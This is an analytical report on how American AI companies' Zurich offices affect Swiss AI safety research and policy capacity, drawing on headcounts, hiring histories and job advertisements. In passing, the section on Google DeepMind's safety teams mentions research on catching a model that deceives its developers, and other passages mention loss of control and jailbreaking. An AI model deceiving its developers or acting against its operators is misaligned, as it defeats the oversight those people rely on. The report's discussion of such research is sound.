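# Frontier AI company offices in Zurich and their effect on Swiss AI safety research

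## What is being asked, and what would count as strengthening or draining?

The American AI companies Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all employ researchers in Zurich. They hire graduates of Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne. Google has thousands of staff in Zurich, while OpenAI and Anthropic have set up or expanded research there only since 2024.

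Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword* presents the offices as part of a success story in which Switzerland is becoming the world's hub for AI talent. The Zurich newspaper NZZ, however, called their recruiting a brain drain in October 2026, according to *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), a summary in the IT trade magazine Netzwoche. NZZ was worried about digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its digital services without depending on foreign suppliers.

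The question is whether the offices strengthen or drain Switzerland's policy capacity and the AI safety research it has outside the companies. Policy capacity means the people and expertise a state can draw on to understand, regulate and test AI. The answer could be different for AI talent in general. Switzerland could lose half its computer vision graduates to Google without much effect on safety research, while losing five people would noticeably affect a field with only a few dozen.

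### The Swiss institutions and their public money

The federal government founded ETH Zurich in 1854. The university had about 27,000 students in 2025, including some 4,300 doctoral students. EPFL, a federal university since 1969, had about 14,000. The ETH Board supervises both universities and four federal research institutes, and divides the federal money among them.

The ETH AI Center is ETH's central AI institute. It opened with 29 professors as core members, according to *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich*, an announcement from ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories. By the time it advertised its 2026 fellowships, it counted more than 120 professorships. These span all sixteen ETH departments and include five research groups from the universities of Zurich and St. Gallen, so much of the growth probably came from existing professors joining rather than new hiring. The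 centre works mainly through fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. For the 2025 intake it offered five to eight doctoral places, with pay rising from 72,800 francs in the first year to 83,200 in the third.

Taxpayers do not necessarily pay those salaries. ETH Zurich Foundation's *Researchers looking into AI* (2021) credits private donors and a charitable foundation, the Heidi Ras Stiftung, with funding the fellowship programme, which then had 17 doctoral students and 8 postdocs. The complaint that Switzerland pays to train people whom American companies then hire applies to the cost of the professors, the buildings and most of the teaching, but less to the fellows' own pay.

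ETH and EPFL began the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 to build open AI models on public computers. It started with a grant of 10 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is an hour's work by one of the specialised chips used to train AI models. The hours came from Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 such chips, so the grant equals roughly six weeks of the whole machine. The initiative has handed out more hours since. The EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* call for large projects lists 8.5 million for the previous round alone.

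The money is more modest. In 2024 the two universities founded the Swiss National AI Institute, which they lead jointly and which now runs the initiative. In ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, the board committed 20 million francs to the initiative for 2025 to 2028, with further contributions to come from the two universities and from third parties. (The EPFL AI Center mentions 20 million twice in its description of the initiative, in a way that could pass for two grants. The board announced one, and the Swiss AI Initiative lists one on its own site.)

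The initiative's grant of 20 million francs over four years would pay the gross salaries of about 64 doctoral fellows a year at the ETH AI Center's rates, with nothing left over. The initiative reports more than 800 researchers at over ten institutions, but the grant clearly does not employ them; they hold posts elsewhere and come to the initiative for computing time. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* call for large projects in 2025 offered 2 million francs for staff and research costs, with a ceiling of 1 million per project. The initiative is therefore much better placed to give researchers computing time than to employ them.

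Its best-known product is Apertus, an open language model that ETH and EPFL researchers develop together. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that after a year Apertus had four million downloads but was still weak on key tasks. The team released version 1.5 in July 2026 and plans version 2.0 for 2027.

### Frontier companies, safety research and independence

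A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic clearly fit. Microsoft is a less clear case, because it trains its own models but is best known for selling products that run on OpenAI's. The universities that make Apertus do not qualify, despite the model's importance to Switzerland, because they are not companies and Apertus trails the leading models.

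The press usually uses a broader category. Netzwoche includes Meta, Apple and IBM in "Big Tech". The chipmaker Nvidia also has a Zurich office, where its engineers write software for training humanoid robots, according to Blick's *400 Jobs*. A graduate who takes a job there joins a large American technology company, but not a frontier AI company in the sense used here.

AI safety research is work meant to find, measure or prevent harm from AI systems. The harm may come from misuse, security failures or loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Testing whether a chatbot will help plan a cyberattack is safety research, and so is looking for ways to prevent it from helping. The category has a blurry boundary because the definition depends on the researcher's purpose. Applicants for the ETH AI Center's 2025 fellowships could choose among twelve areas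 of basic AI research, including "Safety, reliability, and robustness" and, as a separate area, interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. A thesis on interpretability could be safety research, or it could be motivated only by curiosity.

Independent research here means research in which no AI company controls the questions, funding or publication. Immo Invest's *A global centre for artificial intelligence* reports that when ETH and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative, ETH's vice president for research, Christian Wolfrum, argued that science had to take a leading role so that AI "is not left to multinational corporations alone", and that only this could guarantee independent research. Wolfrum was talking mostly about who owns the models and the machines, while the definition here concerns who makes decisions about the research.

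Research can be independent even if a company helps fund it. Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company, is a strategic partner of the Swiss National AI Institute and offers Apertus to its own customers, so it has a commercial interest in what the institute produces. The institute's work is still independent if ETH and EPFL researchers pick the topics and publish whatever they find, but it would not be if a contract let Swisscom block a paper.

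A company's own safety team can do safety research, but that research is not independent. Suppose a team in the Zurich office of a frontier company spends a year cataloguing the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, then publishes the catalogue. This is safety research by any reasonable standard, and it may be better than what a university group could do, because the team can examine the inside of a model that outsiders can reach only through a chat window. It is not independent, because the company chose the problem, paid for the work and could have kept the results to itself. That does not make the findings false, but if the team concluded that the next model was too dangerous to sell, its employer would decide whether the Swiss authorities heard about it, and a Swiss regulator who wanted a second opinion would have to find it elsewhere.

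Research can also be independent without being about safety, as when a university group uses the Alps supercomputer to make training more energy-efficient. So the offices could increase total safety research in Switzerland while reducing independent safety research by hiring from the universities. Much of the disagreement over whether the offices help or harm comes from some people having total safety research in mind and others only independent safety research.

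### Three things "drain" can mean

People who say that the companies drain Switzerland may mean that graduates leave the country, that graduates stay in Zurich but leave public research for a company, or that people trained in safety leave it for other AI work. An imaginary graduate, Lena, shows how different these meanings can be. She has just finished a doctorate at ETH on making language models resist manipulation, and she has four offers.

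| Lena's next job | Leaves the country? | Leaves public research for a Zurich company? | Leaves safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes image generation faster at an American company's Zurich office | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joins a safety team in the same office | No | Yes | No |
| Tests AI models for the British government in London | Yes | No | No |
| Stays at ETH and turns to modelling proteins | No | No | Yes |

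Switzerland would lose one independent safety researcher whichever offer Lena accepted, but the offers would appear differently in the usual statistics. A count of graduates who join American companies would include both the image-generation job and the safety job without distinguishing them. A count of emigrants would include only the move to London, where Lena would go on doing the work she trained for. Neither would include the switch to proteins, which involves no company and which a shortage of grants for safety topics might explain better than recruitment would.

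NZZ's report shows how easy it is to confuse the meanings of "drain". The newspaper described a brain drain in which Switzerland loses its best minds to other countries, but according to Netzwoche, many of these graduates take jobs in the companies' Swiss branches. Andreas Krause, the machine learning professor who heads the ETH AI Center, told NZZ that a large share of the centre's graduates move to big technology companies, but in the passage that Netzwoche quotes he did not say that they move abroad. His remark is evidence that people leave public research, but little evidence that they leave the country.

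It is debatable whether a move across town is a loss. An engineer who spends the day on Gemini cannot spend it on Apertus, and what she learns belongs to her employer. But she still lives in Zurich, where she can teach a course, found a company or go back to a university more easily than someone in San Francisco could. The institutions have not treated such moves as failures either. When ETH and EPFL founded the national institute, they promised to train AI specialists "for academia and industry" and presented the larger talent pool as a benefit to the local economy. A graduate who takes a job at Google's Zurich office is an intended result of that plan, though Lena's departure is still a loss to independent safety research unless the field gets something in return.

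An office would strengthen Swiss AI safety research if the field got something back from it. The office might bring an experienced safety researcher to Zurich who later takes a university post or advises the federal government. It might pay for doctoral students without choosing their topics, or give academics access to models they could not otherwise study. It might also persuade a student to take up safety because there is now a job to go to after the degree.

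Any of this counts in the offices' favour only if it would not have happened without them. This comparison with a world without the offices is called the counterfactual, and it is easy to get wrong. For example, ETH's president, Joël Mesot, told the Swiss public broadcaster SRF in January 2026 that twice as many professors were applying to the university as before (*Joël Mesot am WEF*). He was answering a question about political pressure on science in the United States and did not mention the companies, so his remark is not evidence that Zurich's AI boom attracted those applicants.

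### What the available evidence can show

Nobody keeps a register of where Swiss AI graduates go, and NZZ found that no exact numbers exist for moves to the big technology companies. The available evidence is a mix of company statements, job advertisements, press counts, alumni lists and a few national statistics.

The companies know whom they employ in Zurich, what those people work on and where they studied. They publish the part that suits them, usually when an office opens or grows. An announcement of a safety team in Zurich is decent evidence that the team exists, but poor evidence of what share of the office works on safety, since the company has no reason to add how many colleagues there work on making the models more capable.

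Job advertisements are often more candid, because an employer who misdescribes a post gets the wrong applicants. The ETH AI Center's advertisement lists the pay and the number of places and shows that fellows could choose safety as a topic, but not how many did. Similarly, a company's advertisement for a safety researcher in Zurich shows that it wanted one at the time, but the post may have stayed empty or gone to someone from London.

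Press counts need the most care because similar-looking numbers can measure different things. In one short article in November 2026, Blick gave figures of over 5,000 people for Google in Zurich, 150 for Anthropic and 400 for Nvidia. Google's figure covers its whole Zurich staff, not only its AI researchers. Anthropic's is the capacity of the offices it rents. Nvidia's is a forecast, and Blick put the company's current staff at over 300. Blick took both Nvidia numbers from another newspaper and noted that the company had confirmed neither.

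National statistics can be less useful, even though they look more solid. Switzerland had more than 110 AI researchers and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in 2025, the highest density in the world, according to the Stanford AI Index, an annual report cited by Swissinfo. That is roughly ten thousand people in a population of just under ten million. Such a figure can show whether researchers are leaving the country, but not whether they are leaving public research, because someone who moves from an ETH laboratory to Google's Zurich office and keeps publishing or patenting is still counted.

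Alumni lists come closest to the evidence needed here. Some fellowship programmes and research groups publish the names and current employers of former members, so a reader can check whether each person still works on safety. Such lists tend to be short, and they lose people who have fallen out of touch. If a list covered all 25 fellows at the ETH AI Center in December 2021, one person changing jobs would shift the percentages by four points. The list also would not show which other offers those people had turned down.

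## How did the companies come to Zurich, and how large are their offices?

Google has had engineers in Zurich for more than twenty years. OpenAI and Anthropic came in the same week of December 2024, as Blick reported at the time, and Microsoft's AI division followed two months later.

Only Google and Anthropic have public headcounts. Google's covers its entire Zurich staff. Anthropic's comes from the Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger, which counted people on LinkedIn who said they worked on AI development for Anthropic in Zurich. The Swiss trade site Inside IT reported the newspaper's count.

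| Company | In Zurich since | Latest public headcount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2004 or earlier | A little over 5,000, all staff | Blick, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2024 | None | |
| Anthropic | Early 2025 | About 20, AI development only | Inside IT, autumn 2026 |
| Microsoft's AI division | February 2025 | None | |

### Google

Urs Hölzle, one of Google's most senior engineers, did much to bring the company to Zurich, and according to Blick, ETH attracted it there. The Zurich office is now Google's largest engineering centre outside the United States.

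Google used to have two AI laboratories. Google Brain had its headquarters in Mountain View, California, and a team in Zurich, while DeepMind had its roots in London. In 2023 Google merged them into Google DeepMind, as The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* recounts. The Zurich researchers became part of the new organisation but stayed in the city. Reports about people who left Google's Zurich office after the merger call them DeepMind researchers, even when they had spent most of their careers in Brain.

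Google DeepMind employs around 2,000 people in the United Kingdom, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, but there seems to be no public count of its staff in Zurich. The total of 5,000 for all Google staff doesn't show how many do AI research. A share of one in a hundred would be 50 people, and one in twenty would be 250, more than ten times Anthropic's team. Both shares are hypothetical, and public information gives no reason to prefer either. Outsiders probably know less about Google's research staff in Zurich than about any other company's there, even though Google is the largest employer of AI researchers in the city.

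Office space is not a reliable guide to how many people a company employs in Zurich. Blick reported that Google left two newly renovated, well-located buildings, on General-Guisan-Quai and Müllerstrasse, empty for years.

Google's AI leadership has also moved further from Zurich. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it from London, handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to Mountain View earlier in the year. The Straits Times describes this as an effort to concentrate the leadership at headquarters, partly because having researchers on two continents had made decisions harder. It is too early to tell how this will affect the Zurich office, which could keep all its researchers and still have less say over what they work on.

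### OpenAI

In early December 2024, OpenAI told its employees in an internal memo, which Wired published, that it would open an office in Zurich. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office, would lead it. This account comes from *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich* by Greater Zurich Area, which markets the region to foreign companies. The three had worked together for years. Beyer and Kolesnikov were staff research scientists, a senior post, and Zhai ranked above them, according to Heise's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*.

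OpenAI already had offices in Dublin, London, Paris and Brussels, but Heise noted that they focused less on developing new technology. The Zurich team was supposed to start with multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work*. Its first office was in a co-working space on Beethovenstrasse, near the banks of Paradeplatz.

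The three founders stayed less than seven months. In June 2025 Meta hired all of them for its new "superintelligence" group. The press first reported this from unnamed sources. Beyer later confirmed on X that he, Kolesnikov and Zhai were joining Meta, and said he would stay in Zurich, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025). An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed that the three had left, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*.

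It is much less clear what remains of the office. In August 2026 Swissinfo still included OpenAI among the companies that had increased their research investment in Zurich over the previous two years, and in November Blick listed it among the companies competing for the city's best people. Neither gave a staff count or named anyone who works there. In July 2026 a job board advertised an OpenAI *Forward Deployed Engineer* job in Zurich. Engineers in this role build systems for OpenAI's large customers and do not train models. The job board's copy also labelled the job as remote and worldwide, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI even had a desk for the engineer in Zurich.

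In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would make London its largest research hub outside the United States. At the time it had only about 30 researchers there, according to City AM, so it would be surprising if it had a much larger group in Zurich. The evidence suggests that OpenAI has some presence in Zurich and that any research team there is small, though there may not be one.

### Anthropic

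Anthropic announced its Zurich office in December 2024 and named Neil Houlsby as its head on 13 February 2025. Davies reports in *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office* that Houlsby had spent ten years at Google after a doctorate in machine learning at Cambridge. The office was Anthropic's third in Europe, after London in 2023 and Dublin in 2024.

Greater Zurich Area, which promotes the region, said Zurich would be a hub for Anthropic's European operations as well as for research. Later in 2025, when Anthropic announced more than 100 new European jobs, it called Zurich a "small research-focused office" and said that most of the jobs would go to Dublin and London. Anthropic's description is more credible because it had little reason to play down its own office while announcing an expansion, whereas a regional promoter has an obvious reason to play it up.

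In January 2026 Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* to join a "growing Pre-training team in Zurich". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training a model. By the autumn the Tages-Anzeiger's search found about 20 people, roughly half of whom had joined in the previous six months. If few people had left in the meantime, the first ten hires took more than a year and the next ten about six months.

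A LinkedIn count misses employees who have no profile or don't list their employer, and it can include people who have left but not updated their profile. The Tages-Anzeiger also looked only for people in AI development, so its count leaves out any office managers or recruiters. The true number could easily be 15 or 30, but it is very unlikely to be 100. Anthropic had about 5,000 employees worldwide at the time, according to Blick, so well under one percent of them worked in Zurich. That is still respectable for a research outpost, given that OpenAI had 30 researchers in the city it chose as its main hub abroad.

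Reports that Anthropic will soon become much bigger in Zurich are based on a lease. The property consultancy Colliers announced in autumn 2026 that it had let about 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, a former main post office on the river Limmat, to an international technology company it did not name. The Tages-Anzeiger then reported, citing people familiar with the letting, that the tenant was Anthropic. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Moneycab's *Presse*, an agency report. The owner is renovating the building and expects the offices to be ready in the first half of 2027.

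The floor area in the newspaper's report matches the one in Colliers's announcement, so the lease is not in doubt, but the tenant's name depends on the newspaper's sources. The widely circulated annual rent of two million francs is an estimate. The Tages-Anzeiger multiplied the 2,500 square metres by the 800 francs per square metre that Colliers was asking for smaller spaces in the same building.

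According to the reports, Anthropic's Zurich office has room for about 150 *Arbeitsplätze*, a German word that can mean either desks or jobs. Blick's *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* reported that Anthropic wanted to create 150 jobs, but the figure is only the capacity of the office.

The number of desks could differ a lot from the number of jobs. Anthropic requires Zurich staff to be in the office only a quarter of the time, according to its job advertisements, so 150 desks could serve a considerably larger team. The desks could also stand empty, as Google's two buildings did for years. If Anthropic is the tenant, the lease suggests that someone at the company expects a team several times larger than 20, but it does not commit Anthropic to hiring anyone.

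### Microsoft

Microsoft has two groups in Zurich. Marc Pollefeys, who is also a professor at ETH, leads the Mixed Reality and AI Lab. Mixed reality combines digital images with a view of the physical world, for example in a headset. The other group belongs to Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models and its Copilot assistant. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and left Google in 2022, runs the division.

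In February 2025 Suleyman announced that he had hired three people from Google DeepMind for a new Microsoft office in Zurich (Dyos, 2025, *Microsoft’s AI boss just raided Google*). Marco Tagliasacchi and Zalán Borsos had built Audio Overviews, a Google feature that turns documents into a spoken conversation between two AI podcast hosts. Matthias Minderer had worked on computer vision. Google and Microsoft did not immediately answer Fortune's questions, but Suleyman and the researchers wrote about the hires on LinkedIn. Minderer described himself there as a founding member of the new office and said he would work with colleagues in London and the United States (Windows Central, *Microsoft AI CEO headhunted 3 former colleagues from Google DeepMind*).

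Microsoft AI was still hiring in Zurich more than a year later, in May 2026, when it advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, AI Multimodal* to join its superintelligence team, with the stated aim of training the world's most capable frontier models. The Zurich team works on the models that Microsoft trains for itself, so it is part of the case for counting Microsoft as a frontier AI company.

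Nobody has published a headcount for either group. The team had three people when Suleyman, who was recruiting for it, announced the hires and called Zurich "an important hub" alongside London.

### Meta, Apple, Nvidia and Project Prometheus

Other American companies have expanded in Zurich over the same period. Meta took 10,000 square metres in a new building on the lake in 2025, four times the space Anthropic has reportedly rented, and spent about four million francs converting two more floors at Sihlcity, according to Blick. Apple had hired several AI specialists from Google for what the Financial Times called a "secret European lab", according to Greater Zurich Area, and has recently taken more office space. Nvidia had around 200 people in the city in December 2024 and more than 300 in November 2026, according to unconfirmed figures from Blick. The newest arrival is Project Prometheus,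 an AI company that Jeff Bezos founded in 2025 with 6.2 billion dollars. Its executives began advertising jobs in Zurich in early 2026, but the Swiss press could not find out what the company planned there, according to Swissinfo's *Bezos AI firm ‘Project Prometheus’ opening Zurich office*.

### The founders all came from Google

The seven publicly named researchers who started the Zurich research offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all came from Google DeepMind. Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai joined OpenAI, Houlsby joined Anthropic, and Tagliasacchi, Borsos and Minderer joined Microsoft.

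Five of the seven (Beyer, Kolesnikov, Zhai, Houlsby and Minderer) had co-written *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, a 2020 Google Brain paper with twelve authors. It introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. This made it easier to build one model that handles both text and images, the kind of model all three companies wanted when they came to Zurich. To a large extent, the three competitors opened their offices there by hiring from the same Google team.

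These seven hires made the news, but a journalist has no reason to write about a new doctoral graduate who joined OpenAI in the same week as Beyer. The names are therefore good evidence of who led the offices, but not of who the first twenty employees at each were. Nobody has published where the rest of Anthropic's Zurich staff worked or studied before joining.

Google had already hired the seven founders, so Swiss public research lost nobody when they changed employers, and Zurich gained nobody. Beyer lived in Zurich while he worked for Google, OpenAI and Meta, and the press presented him as a recruiting success for two of the three. Adding up such announcements would therefore overstate the growth of Zurich's AI sector.

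Hiring between companies can also draw people out of universities indirectly. When OpenAI hires a researcher from Google, Google can fill the gap with a new ETH doctoral graduate, who then counts as a Google hire even though OpenAI's arrival created the vacancy. It is unknown whether this happens often in Zurich, but company-wide figures show that Google DeepMind has kept hiring while people leave.

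Those figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about twelve people in these jobs for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for every one in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the twelve months to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. All three have offices in Zurich, but Zeki's regional figures combine Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so they don't show how many of the moves took place in Zurich.

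Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people had left for reasons including cash-heavy offers, the prospect of shares in companies about to go public, and low morale. Some also disliked DeepMind's shift from open-ended research to improving Gemini, its main family of models.

Google's losses are smaller than the data suggest. Zeki found that 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind specialised in language models or multimodal systems, against 15.6 percent of those who joined, and Nolan reports this as a net loss in the field. But the percentages apply to groups of different sizes. At two arrivals per departure, 100 departures would include about 19 of these specialists and 200 arrivals would include about 31. DeepMind would have more of them than before, though they would make up a smaller share of its staff. Its share of all research hires in the region also fell, from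 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, but rivals were hiring much more, so its share could have fallen even if it hired as many people as before.

### Why Zurich?

The companies' own explanations are brief and mostly about talent. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, called Zurich a leading European technology centre. Anthropic told Blick that the city was an obvious choice because of its research talent, and Houlsby said much the same when he took over the office. Companies have reason to praise a host city, and Chen could have said the same about London or Paris, so these statements reveal little about why they chose Zurich.

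Beyer wrote on social media that he was not moving to San Francisco but opening an office in Zurich, and that he had said he would never leave the city. This suggests that OpenAI wanted three particular researchers and opened an office where they already lived. Beyer's later move to Meta fits this explanation, since he changed employers and again stayed in Zurich. If this is right, the immediate reason for the office was Google's existing staff. It would also help explain why so little is known about the office after the three left, though a lack of news is weak evidence.

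ETH's part in the founding was mostly indirect. It drew Google to Zurich, and Google built up the teams that the other companies hired from. At least one of the seven founders, Borsos, went from a doctorate at ETH to Google and then to one of the newer companies, while Houlsby took his doctorate at Cambridge and Minderer at Harvard. ETH probably matters more directly now that the offices are growing, because the city has a limited number of experienced Google researchers to hire. When Project Prometheus arrived, Swissinfo named the supply of ETH graduates as one of Zurich's attractions for large technology companies.

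Quality of life helps to keep people in Zurich. Blick mentions the public transport, the low crime rate and the mountains. Zurich is one of the most expensive cities in Europe, but its researchers can still look cheap to an American employer. The technology author Alexander Brunner told the newspaper about an investor who comes to Switzerland to buy technical talent at a low price. This is a single anecdote, and it is hard to reconcile with the salaries of up to 680,000 francs that Anthropic advertised in Zurich in spring 2026.

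Regulation is the most disputed reason. Switzerland has no general AI law. Pollefeys told Swissinfo that the country prefers to watch how other countries' rules work before deciding whether it needs its own, and that this leaves companies more room to experiment. Brunner criticized the European Union's AI Act, saying that nobody understands it and that it creates great uncertainty. This argument has some merit for a start-up that has to choose where to develop and sell its first product.

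The argument about regulation is weaker for the frontier companies, because the AI Act applies to companies that put their models on the EU market, wherever their researchers work. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore cannot avoid it by training part of a model in Zurich. Both companies also have offices inside the EU, and Anthropic planned to put many of its new European jobs in Dublin. The people who stress regulation also have some interest in it. Pollefeys runs a Microsoft laboratory. Alexandre Meldem, who made a similar argument to Swissinfo, works for Deep Tech Nation Switzerland, a foundation that UBS and Swisscom set up to promote the country's competitiveness. Neither is necessarily wrong, but the founders and companies did not mention regulation in the explanations they gave when the offices opened.

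Meldem also thinks that political neutrality attracts AI companies because it shelters them from disputes between Washington, Beijing and Brussels. He said that the recent controversies around American AI laboratories would never happen in Switzerland. In June 2026 the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable model, and the company had to withdraw it from the market without notice. Anthropic's Zurich office, which was already open, did not protect it from the order. Swiss neutrality may shelter Swiss companies from such decisions, but an American company is still subject to US rules when it opens an office abroad.

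Immigration policy may explain some of the recent growth. The number of AI specialists moving to the United States fell by 80 percent in a year, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Swissinfo, after the US made work visas harder to get. Pollefeys says Switzerland can still attract top specialists from the EU, the United States and the Middle East. A company that cannot bring a researcher to California may well offer them a job in Zurich instead. This cannot be why OpenAI and Anthropic chose Zurich in December 2024, before the current US administration took office, but it is a plausible reason for them to hire there now.

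## Do the Zurich offices do safety research?

Google DeepMind does some safety research in Zurich, where it employs people to make Gemini safer and has been recruiting for that work since at least February 2025. Anthropic's Zurich office works mainly on making Claude more capable, although some jobs there also affect how safe the model is. OpenAI and Microsoft have said little about their Zurich research, and what they have said concerns multimodal models.

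### What the companies say about their teams

OpenAI hired the three founders of its Zurich office to work on multimodal models. After they left for Meta, OpenAI does not seem to have described any other research at the office.

Anthropic has said a little more about its office. When Neil Houlsby was put in charge, he said in an announcement on the Greater Zurich Area website that his team was developing multimodal capabilities for Claude. In the same announcement, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said Houlsby would hire researchers for "core technical challenges in safe, and responsible ML and AI". Kaplan's description would fit almost any team at a company that calls itself an AI safety company. Houlsby, who had to do the hiring, was more specific, and the work he described has little to do with safety.

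Google DeepMind's careers page lists Zurich among ten locations without specifying which teams work where. In early 2025 the company advertised for two safety teams in one posting, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*, and offered London, Zurich, New York, Mountain View or San Francisco. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI team, explained in the last footnote of the company's hiring post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, that Zurich applied only to Gemini Safety.

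Gemini Safety is responsible for how Google's current models behave, while AGI Safety & Alignment studies severe harms from more advanced systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The AGI team's research includes how to supervise a model on tasks that its supervisors find hard to judge, and how to catch a model that deceives its developers. Both teams do safety research in the sense used here, but someone who worries mainly about loss of control will care more about the AGI team, which was not hiring in Zurich.

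This may have changed since. In early 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety* to coordinate people in Mountain View, New York, London and Zurich. The job covered both Gemini's safety training and AGI safety research, so the Zurich staff could work on either. Given Shah's footnote, they probably work on Gemini.

### What the job advertisements ask for

Nearly every job advertisement from these companies mentions safety, so the word alone is poor evidence that a job involves safety research. Anthropic opens its advertisements with its mission of creating "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems", whatever the job. Google DeepMind wrote that safety and ethics are its highest priority in an advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026). The job was to design multimodal models in Zurich, and none of the listed duties concerned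 safety. The duties are better evidence, especially when they name a particular harm.

By this standard, Google DeepMind clearly described safety research when it advertised for a *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* in Zurich in March 2026. The scientist would make Gemini harder to manipulate, with a focus on "high-stakes abuse risks", and design tests to find gaps in its safety and fairness. The duties also include making the model as helpful as possible, which belongs in a safety job because a model that avoided harm by refusing every question about chemistry would be much less useful.

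Google DeepMind asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and for significant experience in post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. Safety experience was an advantage but not a requirement. Lena, the imaginary graduate with a doctorate on resisting manipulation, would have a good chance. Before this March post, Google had also advertised in Zurich for a *Research Engineer, Gemini Safety* and a *Machine Learning Engineer, Gemini Safety*.

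Google also recruits for AI security in Zurich. In July 2026 it advertised for a *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026). A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before others do, and this one focuses on AI agents, which act on their own. The post could be based in Mountain View, New York or Zurich, so Google may have filled it outside Zurich. Two other advertisements were for Zurich only. Google sought a *Security Engineer, AI Agent Security*, preferably with AI security research experience, and a *Security Engineer, Information Security Engineering Product AI Research and Security* (2026), preferably someone who knew how attackers exploit AI systems and how to stop them.

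Looking for ways to hijack an AI agent counts as safety research in this report because the definition includes security failures. The engineers may still spend most of their time checking products before release rather than doing research. Google DeepMind also hires in Zurich for ordinary product work, such as making the Gemini app more personal.

Anthropic's vacancies are easier to survey, because the company lists them by city on one page. In April 2026, *Join our team* listed four openings in Zurich. One was in pre-training, one was in post-training, and two were for a manager and an incident manager in detection and response, which finds and handles computer break-ins. Anthropic has also hired a *Senior Security Software Engineer, eBPF & Security Sensors* in Zurich to build tools for the same purpose. This work may well prevent harm, since the theft of a dangerous model could have serious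 consequences, but it protects the company's computers and is not AI research.

The pre-training job is clearly capability work. Anthropic listed six sample projects in the advertisement, including faster attention mechanisms (the parts of a model that relate each word to the others), new model designs and training runs on thousands of chips. Only one, interactive pictures of what happens inside a model, could contribute to safety research, by helping people interpret the model, though the advertisement doesn't mention that use.

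Anthropic added a cybersecurity research post in Zurich in September 2026. In November it was advertising jobs there in post-training, cybersecurity and advising Swiss companies on adopting its technology, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic expandiert in der Schweiz*. HeadTopics condenses other outlets' articles, in this case one from the Swiss newspaper 20 Minuten, and its summary is garbled in places (it gives an annual salary as 22 weeks of parental leave). Anthropic's advertisements confirm the two research posts. HeadTopics also reports that Anthropic is building a sales team in Zurich for banks and drug companies. If so, part of the office's growth will be outside research.

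OpenAI's known vacancies in Zurich also involve working with customers. Besides the engineer to build systems for large clients, it was looking for a *Strategic Delivery Lead, International Public Sector*, based in London, Zurich or Munich, to help governments adopt its products.

### Does post-training or cybersecurity work make a model safer?

Post-training can make a model safer, more capable or both, depending on what the trainers reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The model becomes safer if they prefer answers that refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and more capable if they prefer programs with fewer bugs. An engineer could use the same code for both and switch between them in an afternoon.

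Anthropic's Zurich job advertisement *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* mentions "capabilities, alignment, and safety" together. The engineer would use human feedback and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers developed both methods partly to make models behave better, but companies also use them to make chatbots more pleasant and useful, so the methods alone don't show whether the job is safety research.

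The job descriptions suggest that Google's Gemini Safety scientist works more directly on safety than Anthropic's post-training engineer in Zurich. The scientist's goal is a model that does better on tests of safety and fairness, while the engineer's is better "production model quality", which covers everything customers might notice. Anthropic treats a keen interest in AI safety as a bonus for the Zurich job, but it asks for some familiarity with technical AI safety research when recruiting for research that feeds into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on the safeguards that more powerful models need.

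The post-training job therefore seems to be capability work with a safety component. Nobody outside the company can tell how large that component is. It might take a tenth of the engineer's time or half of it, and the share could change with every new version of Claude.

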